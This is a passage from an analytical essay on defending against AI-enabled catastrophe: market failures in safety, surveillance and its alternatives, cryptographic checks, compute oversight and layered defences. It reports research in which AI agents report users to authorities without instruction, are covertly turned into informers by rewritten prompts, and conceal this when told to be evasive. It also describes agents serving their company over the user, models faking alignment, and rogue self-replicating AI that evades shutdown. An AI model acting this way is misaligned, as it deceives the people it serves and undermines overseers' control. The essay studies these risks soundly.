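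Normal competition supplies some kinds of safety well. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the aircraft's reputation never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to make safer jets. Passengers could see the danger, bore it themselves and could choose another aircraft. Nielsen calls this feedback the safety loop. It works badly when the harm falls on strangers, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to a cause.

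Most defences against mass destruction also protect people who don't pay for them, so buyers tend to spend too little. Suppose that clean air equipment costs a school $10,000 a year, saves it $4,000 in staff sick leave and saves families and the rest of the town $20,000 in illness. The equipment is worth far more than it costs, but a school that counts only its own budget will not buy it. Protection against a rare pandemic is even harder to sell, because most buyers will never see it work. A software company has a related reason to spend too little on preventing flaws. A flaw can cost the rest of the economy far more than the company is worth, but bankruptcy limits the company's own losses.

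Governments can subsidise defensive equipment, require it, or tax the activity that creates the danger. Nielsen notes that societies have dealt with problems like the ozone hole mostly through institutions created to address them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government ordered vaccines before regulators had authorised them, so manufacturers could build capacity without bearing all the risk.

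Nielsen thinks deciding which technologies are protective is much harder than it sounds. A missile shield looks defensive, but it could make a country more willing to attack first because it would fear retaliation less. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended pursuing superintelligence early, partly because it might help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Few people worried about AI would now call superintelligence a protective technology. Nielsen suggests repeated, independent reviews instead of a permanent list of protective technologies. Investments in fire-resistant buildings, aircraft safety, cleaner air and better protective equipment are much easier to judge, since their main effect is to prevent harm from many causes.

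### When progress is too fast

Toner accepts that adaptation might fail. She writes that she would not particularly like our chances if several new threats appeared within a few years, along with economic disruption, international conflict and the possibility of losing control of superintelligent AI. Adaptation could fail against even a single threat if the buffer were too short or the repairs too difficult.

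Faster AI progress leaves less time to build each defence and requires more defences to be built at once. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every year, each takes three years to defend against, and attackers get it four years after it appears. Society then runs three defence programmes at once and finishes each a year before attackers get the capability. If AI progress doubles in speed, a new capability appears every six months and attackers get it after two years. Each defence is now a year late, and six programmes compete for the same engineers, officials and money. AI might speed up the defences too, but Toner's list of them includes training, stockpiles and factories, which AI is unlikely to double in speed.

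Defenders can also lose a buffer that seemed secure. Toner mentions that a new technique might suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. Since anyone can have copies of those models, defenders would get no delay. Aspen Digital finds that open-weight models, with the software people build around them, are approaching parity with Anthropic's closed models, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The date a model's weights are published may therefore be a poor guide to when it becomes dangerous.

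Some readers who replied to Toner's post draw a different conclusion from hers. One asks why people shouldn't slow AI down if coordination is at all possible, since AI progress may be exponential and adaptation may not be. The same reader fears that totalitarian surveillance might become necessary, and thinks countries would design it less catastrophically if they did not have to build it in a hurry. The replies also include a worry that the world may be unable to change course later if it lets capabilities spread freely.

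Slowing down would help in the calculation above, because halving the speed of progress would double the time between one danger and the next, and between each danger's discovery and its spread. Toner supports delaying particular capabilities, so she disagrees with these readers mainly about how long and how broad the delay should be. Limiting all new frontier models would require much more cooperation between rivals than delaying the release of one. Pilz and colleagues add that a pause works best when few developers have the ability. As costs fall, a long pause has to bind more developers, and would eventually require strict oversight of compute worldwide.

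### Whether the race ends

If new dangers keep appearing, defenders have to keep winning, but some kinds of danger might run out. Defenders could gain a lasting lead in software if they fixed flaws faster than programmers added new ones. Clean air also remains useful when the pathogen changes, unlike a vaccine against one strain.

A limit to AI performance could also end the race, but not necessarily in the defenders' favour. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, a level beyond which more computing adds little to what a model can usefully do. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one now makes little difference. When leaders reach a ceiling, everyone else catches up, and defenders can run more copies of their models but no longer have better ones. This is good news if defence is possible, because no further danger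 of that kind will follow, but otherwise the defenders' disadvantage becomes permanent.

Nielsen suspects that the problem would remain even if AI replaced humans, a prospect some people welcome. Any successor would also keep inventing technologies, probably more powerful ones, and would need to stop them from destroying it. He admits that centuries of falling murder rates and deaths from disease are hard to reconcile with this view, because they suggest that societies can grow safer as they grow more powerful.

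Society could survive even if the race never ends. Suppose each new dangerous ability carries a 5% chance of catastrophe before defences catch up. After 20 such abilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. Now suppose the first ability carries the same 5% risk, but each later one is half as risky as the one before because society has better buildings, quicker factories and more practice. The total chance then stays just under 10%, however many abilities follow. Defences might therefore prevent disaster indefinitely if each one also makes the next threat easier to handle, but if people must rebuild them from nothing for each threat, they can only postpone it.

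## Whether defence by AI everywhere is itself universal monitoring

Defenders who rely on AI would eventually put it in most computers, networks and buildings. An AI that protects a laptop from intruders can also see what the laptop's owner writes. A defence on that scale might therefore watch everyone, which the alternatives to monitoring every processor are meant to avoid. Whether it does depends on what the AI can see, whom it tells and whether people can refuse it.

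### Five features of monitoring

Five features together make something like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon universal monitoring:

1. It observes private activity, such as messages, files and behaviour at home.
2. It covers everyone.
3. It reports to an authority with power over the people it observes.
4. It can intervene against them.
5. Nobody can decline it.

Many ordinary institutions have some of these features. A doctor learns private things about patients, and nobody can opt out of the tax office. The third and fifth features contribute most to turning observation into control. Information gives nobody much power if it never reaches an authority, and people who are free to opt out can do so if the authority abuses the information.

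| Form of defence | Observes private activity | Covers everyone | Reports to an authority | Intervenes against the person | Impossible to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened software and buildings | No | Possibly | No | No | Sometimes |
| Personal AI that guards its owner | Yes | Only those who want one | No | No | No |
| AI service that refuses dangerous requests | Yes, the requests | Its users | No | Only by withholding help | No |
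| AI that reports its user | Yes | Its users | Yes | Yes, through the police | Not while other services exist |
| AI that patrols networks and public space | Partly | Everyone who passes through | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

Hardening software and buildings is not monitoring. A patched program rejects an attack without identifying who sent it, and an air filter removes a virus without identifying who breathed it out. A government could require both without learning anything about anyone. A security product that sends its maker a log of everything the customer does is monitoring, as is an AI that reports its user.

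A personal AI might read its owner's mail to catch fraud and test the owner's devices for flaws. It sees a great deal, but as long as it works for the owner, it tells only the owner, who can switch it off. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses the term "agentic loyalty problem" for an agent that serves the company behind it instead. If a shopper asks for an item under $500 and the agent finds it at $450 and $425, it might choose the $450 one because its company has a deal with the seller, and the shopper would never know. A personal AI that serves its company could also pass on its owner's secrets without the owner knowing.

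A service that refuses dangerous requests has to read them, but it takes no further action after refusing. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general version of this approach, in which AI agents are loyal to the people who direct them only within the law. Legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but current models can already reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability.

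O'Keefe and his co-authors worry most about governments, whose "AI henchmen" might follow unlawful orders more willingly than human officials do. A law-following agent would refuse to spy illegally on a minister's opponents, so law-following AI could also restrain the other kinds. But it would give no protection if the legislature had legalised the spying.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, are much less sure about strict rules for private users, which could seriously reduce personal liberty. They compare automated compliance with perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law, as with traffic rules. Enforcing a ban on a short list of catastrophic acts would cause less resentment than enforcing the whole criminal code.

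The dividing line is therefore between AI that refuses a request and AI that reports the user. After a refusal, no official learns anything and the user can go elsewhere. An AI that reports its user has three of the five features, and would have all five if the law required such an AI on every device. AI that patrols a network or a street is harder to classify. If it looks only for attacks in progress, it resembles an ordinary burglar alarm, but if it reads everybody's private messages, it is universal monitoring for anyone who needs the network.

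### Companies that report their users

The largest AI companies already report some users to the police. OpenAI's procedure became public after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Police said an 18-year-old had killed eight people and injured about 25. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI had banned the suspect's account the previous June without telling the police.

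O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that an automated system had flagged the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. They found no credible and imminent plan. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police before management decided against it.

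In the months after that decision, OpenAI loosened its criteria. It may now refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a method and a time, and O'Leary says it would refer the same account today. The suspect had also opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in October it had made more than 200 police referrals from July to September. If it had 500 million users, that would be one referral for every 2.5 million users. The company gave no breakdown, and the figure leaves out people whose conversations reviewers read without contacting the police.

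Anthropic's reviewers reported a Florida woman in September 2026 after she told its chatbot, Claude, that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. She said she was using the conversation as a diary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, this was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. She faces a felony charge under a law against written threats that another person may view. If the charge stands, what she wrote may be a crime partly because the company could read it.

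Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. The consultant Brinsa (2026) complains in a commentary, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, that Anthropic has published no threshold for such referrals. Human review also exposes people who have threatened nobody. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* mentions that contractors checking the quality of output from Microsoft's Copilot image editor could see the photos users had uploaded.

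These systems lack the second and fifth features, since anyone can choose another service or run an open-weight model at home, as a careful attacker probably would. Reporting by companies is therefore better at catching distressed or careless people than people who plan for years. A government that wanted to catch careful attackers would have a reason to make reporting compulsory everywhere.

### Agents that report without instructions

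Some models contact authorities without being asked. Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, invented 303 cases set in companies, schools and police forces. Each included documents about something a person might report, from a dangerous product to an employee's search for a new job. An AI agent had to summarise the documents. It had an email tool and general instructions to follow its values, but no instruction to report anything.

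Six of the ten models reported somebody in at least some cases, four of them rarely. In the detailed results, GLM 5.1 reported in more than 35% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%, though the paper's abstract gives a lower range. In over a third of runs on cases about employees' private lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reported the employer to government bodies for monitoring staff. A model that treats a job search and a dangerous product as equally worth reporting would be a poor guard against mass destruction, because its few useful warnings would be lost among the others.

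The second half of the experiment is more relevant to who controls a guardian. For less than $12, Jeong and colleagues used another AI model to rewrite the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its operator. Afterwards nine of the ten models reported in 75% to 97% of cases, and most still sent no reports about harmless cases. The researchers also asked four of the models whether they had contacted anyone. All four answered truthfully until the researchers added an instruction to be evasive, after which the models admitted it in less than 10% of cases.

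The offices were simulated, and the paper notes that there is no evidence yet of organisations using agents this way. But it shows that a few paragraphs of text can turn an assistant into an informer, and that questioning the assistant may not reveal the change. In a demonstration, the researchers set up a commercial assistant for an imaginary doctoral student, with hidden instructions from the student's supervisor. When the student asked for a to-do list, the assistant told the supervisor about the student's job offer.

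### Why defenders may have to look for preparations

Hardening cannot stop every attack. If a weapon is too destructive to withstand, or defenders have not yet installed the protection, they have to find the attacker before the attack. Some of an attacker's preparation would involve only one person and a model on a home computer, where no AI company sees the questions but another AI on the same computer could.

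If the search for attack preparations is voluntary, attackers will be the first to turn it off. To catch nearly all of them, defenders must therefore make the AI compulsory on every device able to run a dangerous model. The AI must also read private work, alert somebody with the power to act, and support some form of intervention. Finding preparations this reliably requires all five of these features, whoever owns the AI. Because the AI would inspect what each machine was running, it would also amount to universal monitoring of computation.

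This argument is strong, but it applies only to threats that are hard to withstand and need no scarce material. Inspectors can look for nuclear material without reading anyone's files. The harder cases are a pathogen that someone makes without ordering DNA and an AI system acting without human help.

If each guardian belonged to a different person and reported only to that person, no authority would gain a view of everyone. An attacker's guardian would then report only to the attacker, but other people's guardians could still notice whatever reached them, such as an intrusion into their computers, a strange order at their company or an attempt to recruit them. Society already discovers many plots through relatives, sellers and accomplices. Dispersed ownership therefore avoids universal monitoring, but it misses someone who works alone with materials already at hand.

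Others would keep a universal check but limit it to a few specific signs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes a classifier that finds images of child sexual abuse. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images while finding as many abusive ones, so human reviewers would see far fewer innocent pictures. Weapon preparations are harder to recognise, because a question about a virus may come from a student, a vaccine researcher or an attacker. A company can act on vaguer signs, as OpenAI's looser criteria allow, but it will then probably report more innocent people.

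Even a very accurate test would raise many false alarms if it ran on billions of devices. Suppose a guardian on each of five billion devices checks once a day and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. That would produce 5,000 false alarms a day, or about 1.8 million a year, and a human would probably have to read something private after each one.

The third reply is to keep no central record. Each device could do its own checking and send nothing unless it found a match. This would prevent officials from searching through everybody's past, which is one of the worst abuses of mass surveillance. But the check would still be compulsory, and a match would still bring the police. Although a narrow check without a record is much less dangerous than the Panopticon, it is universal monitoring unless ownership is dispersed.

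### Checks that reveal only yes or no

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) study how people can use information for one purpose without making it available for others. They give the example of a sniffer dog, which can show that a bag holds no bomb without revealing what else is in it. Most checks reveal more than they need to. Someone who proves their age with a driving licence also shows their name and address, because nobody would trust a date of birth cut out of the card. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem.

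Two other obstacles are the copy problem and the recursive oversight problem. The copy problem is that a person who has shared information can no longer control what the recipient does with it. Society can appoint an overseer to prevent misuse, but the overseer then sees everything, and someone has to oversee the overseer. This recursive oversight problem is the main difficulty with Bostrom's freedom officers.

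A system with structured transparency lets the right people learn the right things at the right time, and limits what they can do with them. It may need five components:

- Input privacy keeps the information hidden from whoever processes it, as an envelope hides a letter from the postal service.
- Output privacy keeps the recipient from working backwards from the result to the information behind it.
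- Input verification shows that the information comes from a trustworthy source.
- Output verification shows that the processing was correct.
- Flow governance settles who may change the rules.

Cryptography can provide much of this. Suppose two suppliers have sold the same customer 7 and 4 kilograms of a controlled chemical, and the limit is 10. Neither supplier wants to show its sales to the other. Each sends computer A a random number from 0 to 99. It then sends computer B the number that makes the two add up to its sales, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 99.

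| | Computer A receives | Computer B receives |
|---|---|---|
| First supplier (7 kg) | 52 | 55 |
| Second supplier (4 kg) | 90 | 14 |
| Total on the circle | 42 | 69 |

Neither computer can learn anything about the sales from its own numbers, but 42 and 69 add up to 111, which is 11 on the circle, the true total. A longer calculation of the same type can provide output privacy by revealing only whether the total is above 10. If the computers announced 11, the first supplier could subtract its own 7 and learn the other's sales exactly. From a "yes", it would learn only that the other supplier sold more than 3 kilograms.

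Cryptographers call this method secure multi-party computation. With homomorphic encryption, one computer can calculate on data that stays encrypted, though this takes far more computing than working on unencrypted data. Other methods could let a person prove they are over 18 without showing a date of birth. Trask and colleagues warned in 2020 that the field lacked general-purpose software for widespread use.

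A guardian AI might use such methods to run an agreed test on a device and release only a yes or no. People would still have to trust the operators of the two computers not to secretly combine their numbers, and customers not to pass the test by buying under two names. They would also have to trust whoever chooses the test and whoever decides what happens to a person after a "yes".

Output verification can prove that a device ran the agreed test, but citizens can judge the test only if they can read it, and publishing it would show attackers what to avoid. If the test is secret, officials could change it to look for banned opinions instead of weapons, and the encryption would hide the change. Trask and colleagues accept that their tools are morally neutral and that a designer could use perfectly private methods to manipulate people.

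There may also be no good test for dangerous computation. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj describes months spent looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses of AI chips while protecting the privacy of nearly all other users, and concludes that probably none exists. Uranium is easier to monitor because inspectors can watch the fuel and ignore everybody who uses the electricity. Structured transparency does not solve this problem, because it can hide the data that goes into a test but cannot define dangerous work in a way a computer could apply reliably.

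### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen asks whether people could design what he calls provably beneficial surveillance, which would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as much freedom and privacy as they have now. He offers it as a counterpart to proposals for provably safe AI, which he thinks would help only if good actors built the most powerful systems. Surveillance could also cover bad actors. He uses "provably" loosely, to mean proofs where they are possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere, since no proof can cover the whole real world.

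Nielsen is encouraged by how badly past systems were designed for the people under them, because designers could try to fix their main failings. Most had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives, and faced no effective competition. He cites the messaging app Signal as an example of a service that puts its users first. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police, the Stasi, knew about most citizens.

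That last observation is weak evidence for a compulsory system. Apple's customers can buy another phone, and courts and newspapers it does not control limit its power over them. Nielsen's hopes for competition also conflict with his view that surveillance is naturally a monopoly. The most likely solution is to divide one system's functions, so that one body writes the test, another runs it and a third investigates a match. This resembles the separation of police, prosecutors and courts, which works only where each is independent. Nielsen has set out a research question and some promising places to start, but nobody has a design that meets his standard.

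### Who controls the guardians

Older surveillance states needed many people. In 1989 the Stasi had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants in a country of about 16 million, together roughly one person in 60. Some of them could refuse an order, work slowly or leak documents. With guardian AIs, a few engineers could turn millions of them into informers with one update, and Jeong's results suggest that changing the instructions would be enough. Private ownership of the devices would give little protection if one company controlled the updates and a government could give it orders.

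Updates can also cause damage by accident or through an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In an attack discovered in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A guardian AI on every device would have wider powers than either company's product. Its update system would be a prime target for spies, terrorists or a misaligned AI, and an attacker who broke in once could disable the defence and take over the machines it protects.

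Shared control would reduce this risk. Suppose five organisations check each update and four must sign it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful update, and they decide independently, at least four will approve it about once in 2,200 cases, compared with one in ten for a single checker. But the protection disappears if one government appoints all five. Any two could also block an urgent repair. The owner of a personal guardian has a further check, the right to delay an update or change suppliers, which would not be possible under compulsory monitoring.

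The gravest danger is that nobody could ever remove the system. thedavidsj argues that severe control of the world's computing power could produce a permanent authoritarian society, which might be worse than no future at all because of the suffering and loss of liberty it could contain. Whoever ran the controls would hold great power, and the weakening of democracy in many countries makes abuse more likely. The argument applies at least as strongly to a compulsory guardian AI, which could detect an opposition movement while its members were still making their first plans.

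Thedavidsj believes that the risk from such controls is probably much greater than the risk they would prevent. This is the right comparison, though Thedavidsj estimates neither risk. If monitoring cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 2%, and permanent tyranny were equally bad, monitoring would be worth having only if it added less than eight percentage points to the chance of tyranny. The estimate for tyranny must cover every future government that might inherit the system, while the estimate for catastrophe should count only the risk that remains after patches, clean air and material controls. Each of those measures therefore weakens the case for a compulsory guardian without giving anyone the means to build a tyranny.

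## Combining the measures, with and without partial control of computing

No measure works against everything, so the risk that remains after patches, clean air and material controls depends on the threat. Four threats cover most of the range: an engineered pandemic, an attack on the software that runs infrastructure, a crude nuclear device, and an AI that acts and copies itself without human direction. The table gives rough ratings of how well each measure works against them if nobody monitors small machines.

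| Measure | Engineered pandemic | Attack on infrastructure software | Crude nuclear device | AI that copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | Delays it | Delays it | Little effect | Strong until one copy escapes |
| Secrecy and filtered training data | Some effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Controlling materials | Partial | None | Strong | Little effect |
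| Fewer willing people | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | None |
| Patches, clean air and other defences | Strong once in place | Strong where owners install them | Little effect | Partial |
| Partial compute oversight | Delays it | Delays it | Little effect | Limits the number of copies |

Most of the protection against a pandemic has to come from clean air, respirators and vaccines, because they can slow an outbreak whoever caused it. DNA screening reduces the number of attackers who get far enough to start one. Equipping most buildings to clean their air may take decades, and poorer countries may wait longer still. Until then, the world depends on delay and on attackers' lack of skill.

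For infrastructure software, repairing flaws quickly matters most, and backup generators and spare equipment limit the damage when a repair comes too late. Old systems that nobody maintains remain open to attack. Monitoring every processor might catch some attackers, but it would not fix those systems.

Control of fissile material is nearly enough by itself to stop someone from building a nuclear device, since a model on a laptop can explain a design but can't supply plutonium. The remaining dangers are theft from military stocks that international inspectors do not check, and a government giving material away. Monitoring home computers would do little to prevent either.

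Self-copying AI is the hardest case for avoiding universal monitoring, because no measure in the table is strong against it for long.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an attacker must get past a model that refuses to help, a DNA company that screens orders and a health agency that contains outbreaks. If each independently stops 90% of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). With 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is one, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

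Letting a few of 1,000 attempts succeed would be a good result if each success blacked out one town, but not if each could kill billions. To bring the chance of any success below 10%, each of the three layers would have to stop just over 95% of the attempts that reached it. Real layers may be much weaker. DNA screening would stop about 72% of dangerous orders even if companies met the targets for 2030, and three layers that each stopped 70% would let 27 of the 1,000 attempts through.

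The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. If 5% of attempts instead defeat all three for a shared reason, those 50 attempts succeed and about one of the other 950 gets through by luck, making about 51 successes instead of one. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each could still stop 90% of all attempts while about 50 got past all three.

A fourth layer helps only if it doesn't share the weakness of the other three. If it stops 99% of ordinary attempts but fails for the same reason they do, about 50 attempts would still succeed. A layer that stops only half of all attempts, but whose failures are unrelated to theirs, would cut that to about 25.

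### Which layers fail together

Defences that rely on the same AI supplier can fail together. If the same model refuses attackers' requests, repairs software and reviews DNA orders, one trick or fault may defeat all three defences. Buying from several suppliers helps only if their models fail for different reasons.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven AI alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. They calculate that ten independent techniques, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail in one case out of ten billion. If the techniques always failed together, the chance of them all failing would still be 10%, the same as with one technique.

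Three of the cheaper techniques train a model with feedback from people, feedback from another AI, or supervision by a weaker model. According to Dung and Mai's analysis, five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in ability and a model learning early in training to pretend it is aligned. Some techniques with fewer weaknesses cost more or produce less capable models, so companies have a reason to avoid them.

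Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, with representation engineering, in which developers adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. In their analysis, each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, but neither prevents a model from behaving well in training and badly in new situations. The analysis is theoretical, and nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Still, the analysis is a good reason not to count guardian AIs from three companies as three independent layers of protection.

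Several measures can also fail together for reasons unrelated to alignment. Publishing a model's weights removes refusals, identity checks and customer monitoring at once. A power failure would stop air treatment, laboratory tests of sewage and the delivery of patches, so an attacker might target the grid first. If one government pays for inspectors, stockpiles and screening, a single budget cut could weaken all three.

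The best way to reduce this problem is to include layers that need neither AI nor electricity. Respirators in a warehouse still work during a blackout, and a locked vault still protects uranium after someone leaks an AI model.

### What partial compute oversight covers

Partial compute oversight does not cover small private machines. The United States was moving towards parts of it in late 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad or monitor the stock of them. Nvidia had joined other companies in questioning whether this was feasible, but later announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its tracking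 software.

Another bill would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of rented chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. These measures are about rivalry with China, but a government could use the same records to look for secret clusters.

| Form of oversight | What it still does once small machines can run dangerous AI | What it misses |
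|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip production | Makes large secret clusters harder to build | Chips already sold and consumer graphics cards |
| Registering large clusters | Lets governments restrict frontier training and stop copies in data centres | Small private clusters |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Makes it harder for attackers to rent computing on a large scale | Work that a customer divides among providers |
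| Mechanisms on chips | Reveal where a chip is, or stop it working without permission | Older chips, and owners able to tamper with the mechanism |

Tracking chip production is easiest because few factories can make advanced chips. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories making the finer kinds in 2023. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. He suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases and letting them rent computing remotely instead, which would keep the chips in data centres that governments can find.

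A chip could prove its location by answering a coded message from a server whose position is known. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Identity checks are easier to evade. Ansari describes a RAND analysis in which a developer could avoid notice by dividing the training of one large model into 58 smaller runs. Cloud companies would have to share information to detect this.

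*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a more ambitious mechanism. A second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, would check what the chip does and could enforce rules that several countries had agreed on. Inspectors would test a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had secretly altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, calculated the same way as for the three layers.

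Sampling works much less well against a small number of altered devices. An attacker who altered only one would have a 99.9% chance of avoiding the sample. Aarne and Petrie accept that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, though secretly training a new model would take many. Sampling therefore protects better against secret training than against theft of a model's weights.

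### Slowing frontier research

Limits on computing could delay when small groups can train a dangerous model, if those limits slowed the discovery of better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested how much they might slow it. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From the paper that introduced each one, he estimated the total computing its experiments took and the speed of the hardware where the data allowed.

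He then counted how many would have been possible under a cap. A limit of eight H100s, a powerful data-centre GPU, would still have allowed about half, as would a limit on total computing equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The researchers who invented the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, used hardware with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

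Whether a cap limits hardware or total computing also matters. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no total computing, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these needed many chips for a short test. One, a method for training across many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so blocking it would have required a cap on hardware rather than total computing.

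Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His estimate probably overstates what a cap would do, since researchers with less computing would use it more carefully. It could also understate the effect, because the published papers omit failed experiments and some ideas need later tests at a larger scale. He also left out closed models and improvements made after pretraining.

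Caps may have more effect over time, because the amount of hardware used for these improvements has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the typical improvement will need about 1,000 H100s in 2028. Barnett thinks a cap near that level might slow progress by then, and it would still be well below the amount of hardware companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

Even a modest slowdown could help defenders. Suppose a cap blocked half of all improvements, the blocked improvements were worth as much as the rest, and nobody found a cheaper route to them. The computing needed to train a given model would then fall by a factor of about 2.4 each year instead of 6. A group with $1 million would wait almost eight years, instead of almost four, to train a model that first cost $1 billion. That could be enough time to pass a screening law and replace old DNA synthesizers, but not to put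 clean air in most buildings.

This is a best case, because a cap strict enough to block half the improvements would also stop companies from training frontier models. Limits that leave large companies free to work would block far fewer improvements.

### Limiting copies and delaying spread

Oversight of large clusters can also limit how many copies of a dangerous model run at once. If each copy needs eight GPUs, a private cluster of eight can run one copy, while a data centre with 100,000 can run 12,500. This would help most against attacks that need a lot of work, such as searching thousands of networks for flaws, and least against someone who wants advice about a pathogen, because one copy is enough for that.

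The limit weakens once the model fits on a gaming card. More than 100 million personal computers have Nvidia's RTX chips. If an AI took over one in every 1,000 of them, it could run 100,000 copies without using a registered cluster.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They accept that malicious people could use the cards to run models or train them further, but think these people would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models if the oversight system protected them. If the weights leaked, restricting small machines would not help much, because nobody could recall the cards already in homes. Aarne and Petrie would then rely on police and intelligence agencies with their own AI.

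Partial oversight of computing cannot replace control of the weights, because a company with a registered cluster could still publish a dangerous model unless its licence to use the cluster forbids it. With that condition, a government could delay the quickest way dangerous abilities spread, and only large developers would need a licence.

Decentralised training could undermine partial control of computing. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents. Aarne and Petrie doubt that large numbers of home computers could ever train a model that is very powerful for its time. But an attacker needs only a dangerous model, which may be years behind the frontier. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though skilled operators might hide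 it.

Whether delay is enough depends partly on defence. Aarne and Petrie think overseeing the moving frontier will probably be enough, because those with the most computing will have the strongest AI and can use it to build countermeasures. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, are less sure about biotechnology, which may greatly favour the attacker. They want governments to prepare for such cases early, including by developing ways to control access to computing more tightly.

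### The AI that copies itself

Material controls and deterrence would do little against an AI that spreads without human direction, because it needs no uranium or DNA and the threat of prison would not affect it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown, and so keep running after their task has ended. The organisation that started them may believe it has switched them off. No authority can order every computer hosting a copy to stop, so rules for the companies that deploy agents can do little once copies are running outside those companies' control. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), each generation of models brings self-replication closer to working on cheap hardware, where containment becomes much harder.

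The danger from a self-copying AI depends on what it can do compared with the people and AI systems trying to stop it. One with modest abilities might be only a nuisance, like an ordinary computer worm.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He also separates accidents, such as trading agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, from cases where an AI deliberately resists. Automatic cut-offs like the halts on stock exchanges suit accidents, and governments could install them now with fairly little political difficulty.

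Officials facing an AI that resists need measures they can escalate against the things it needs to survive: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. They might isolate some computers and use other AI systems to pursue the AI, then shut down networks and deny it computing power. As a last resort they could cut electricity, though Gruetzemacher accepts that this would catastrophically harm people who depend on it.

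Partial oversight of computing would make the milder steps more useful. Ansari describes a proposal for chips that fall to 1% of their normal performance when their licence expires, so officials could stop copies of the AI in data centres without finding each one. This would be politically difficult, because countries that import chips would be giving the countries that make them, mainly the United States, the power to disable important infrastructure. The AI could also target this control over chips.

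Stopping the AI from spreading doesn't remove it. Gruetzemacher warns that it might leave inactive copies on many devices and start again when officials restore the networks. Suppose it left 1,000 copies and a search had an independent 99.9% chance of finding each one. The chance that at least one copy remained would be about 63%.

### Prevention or containment

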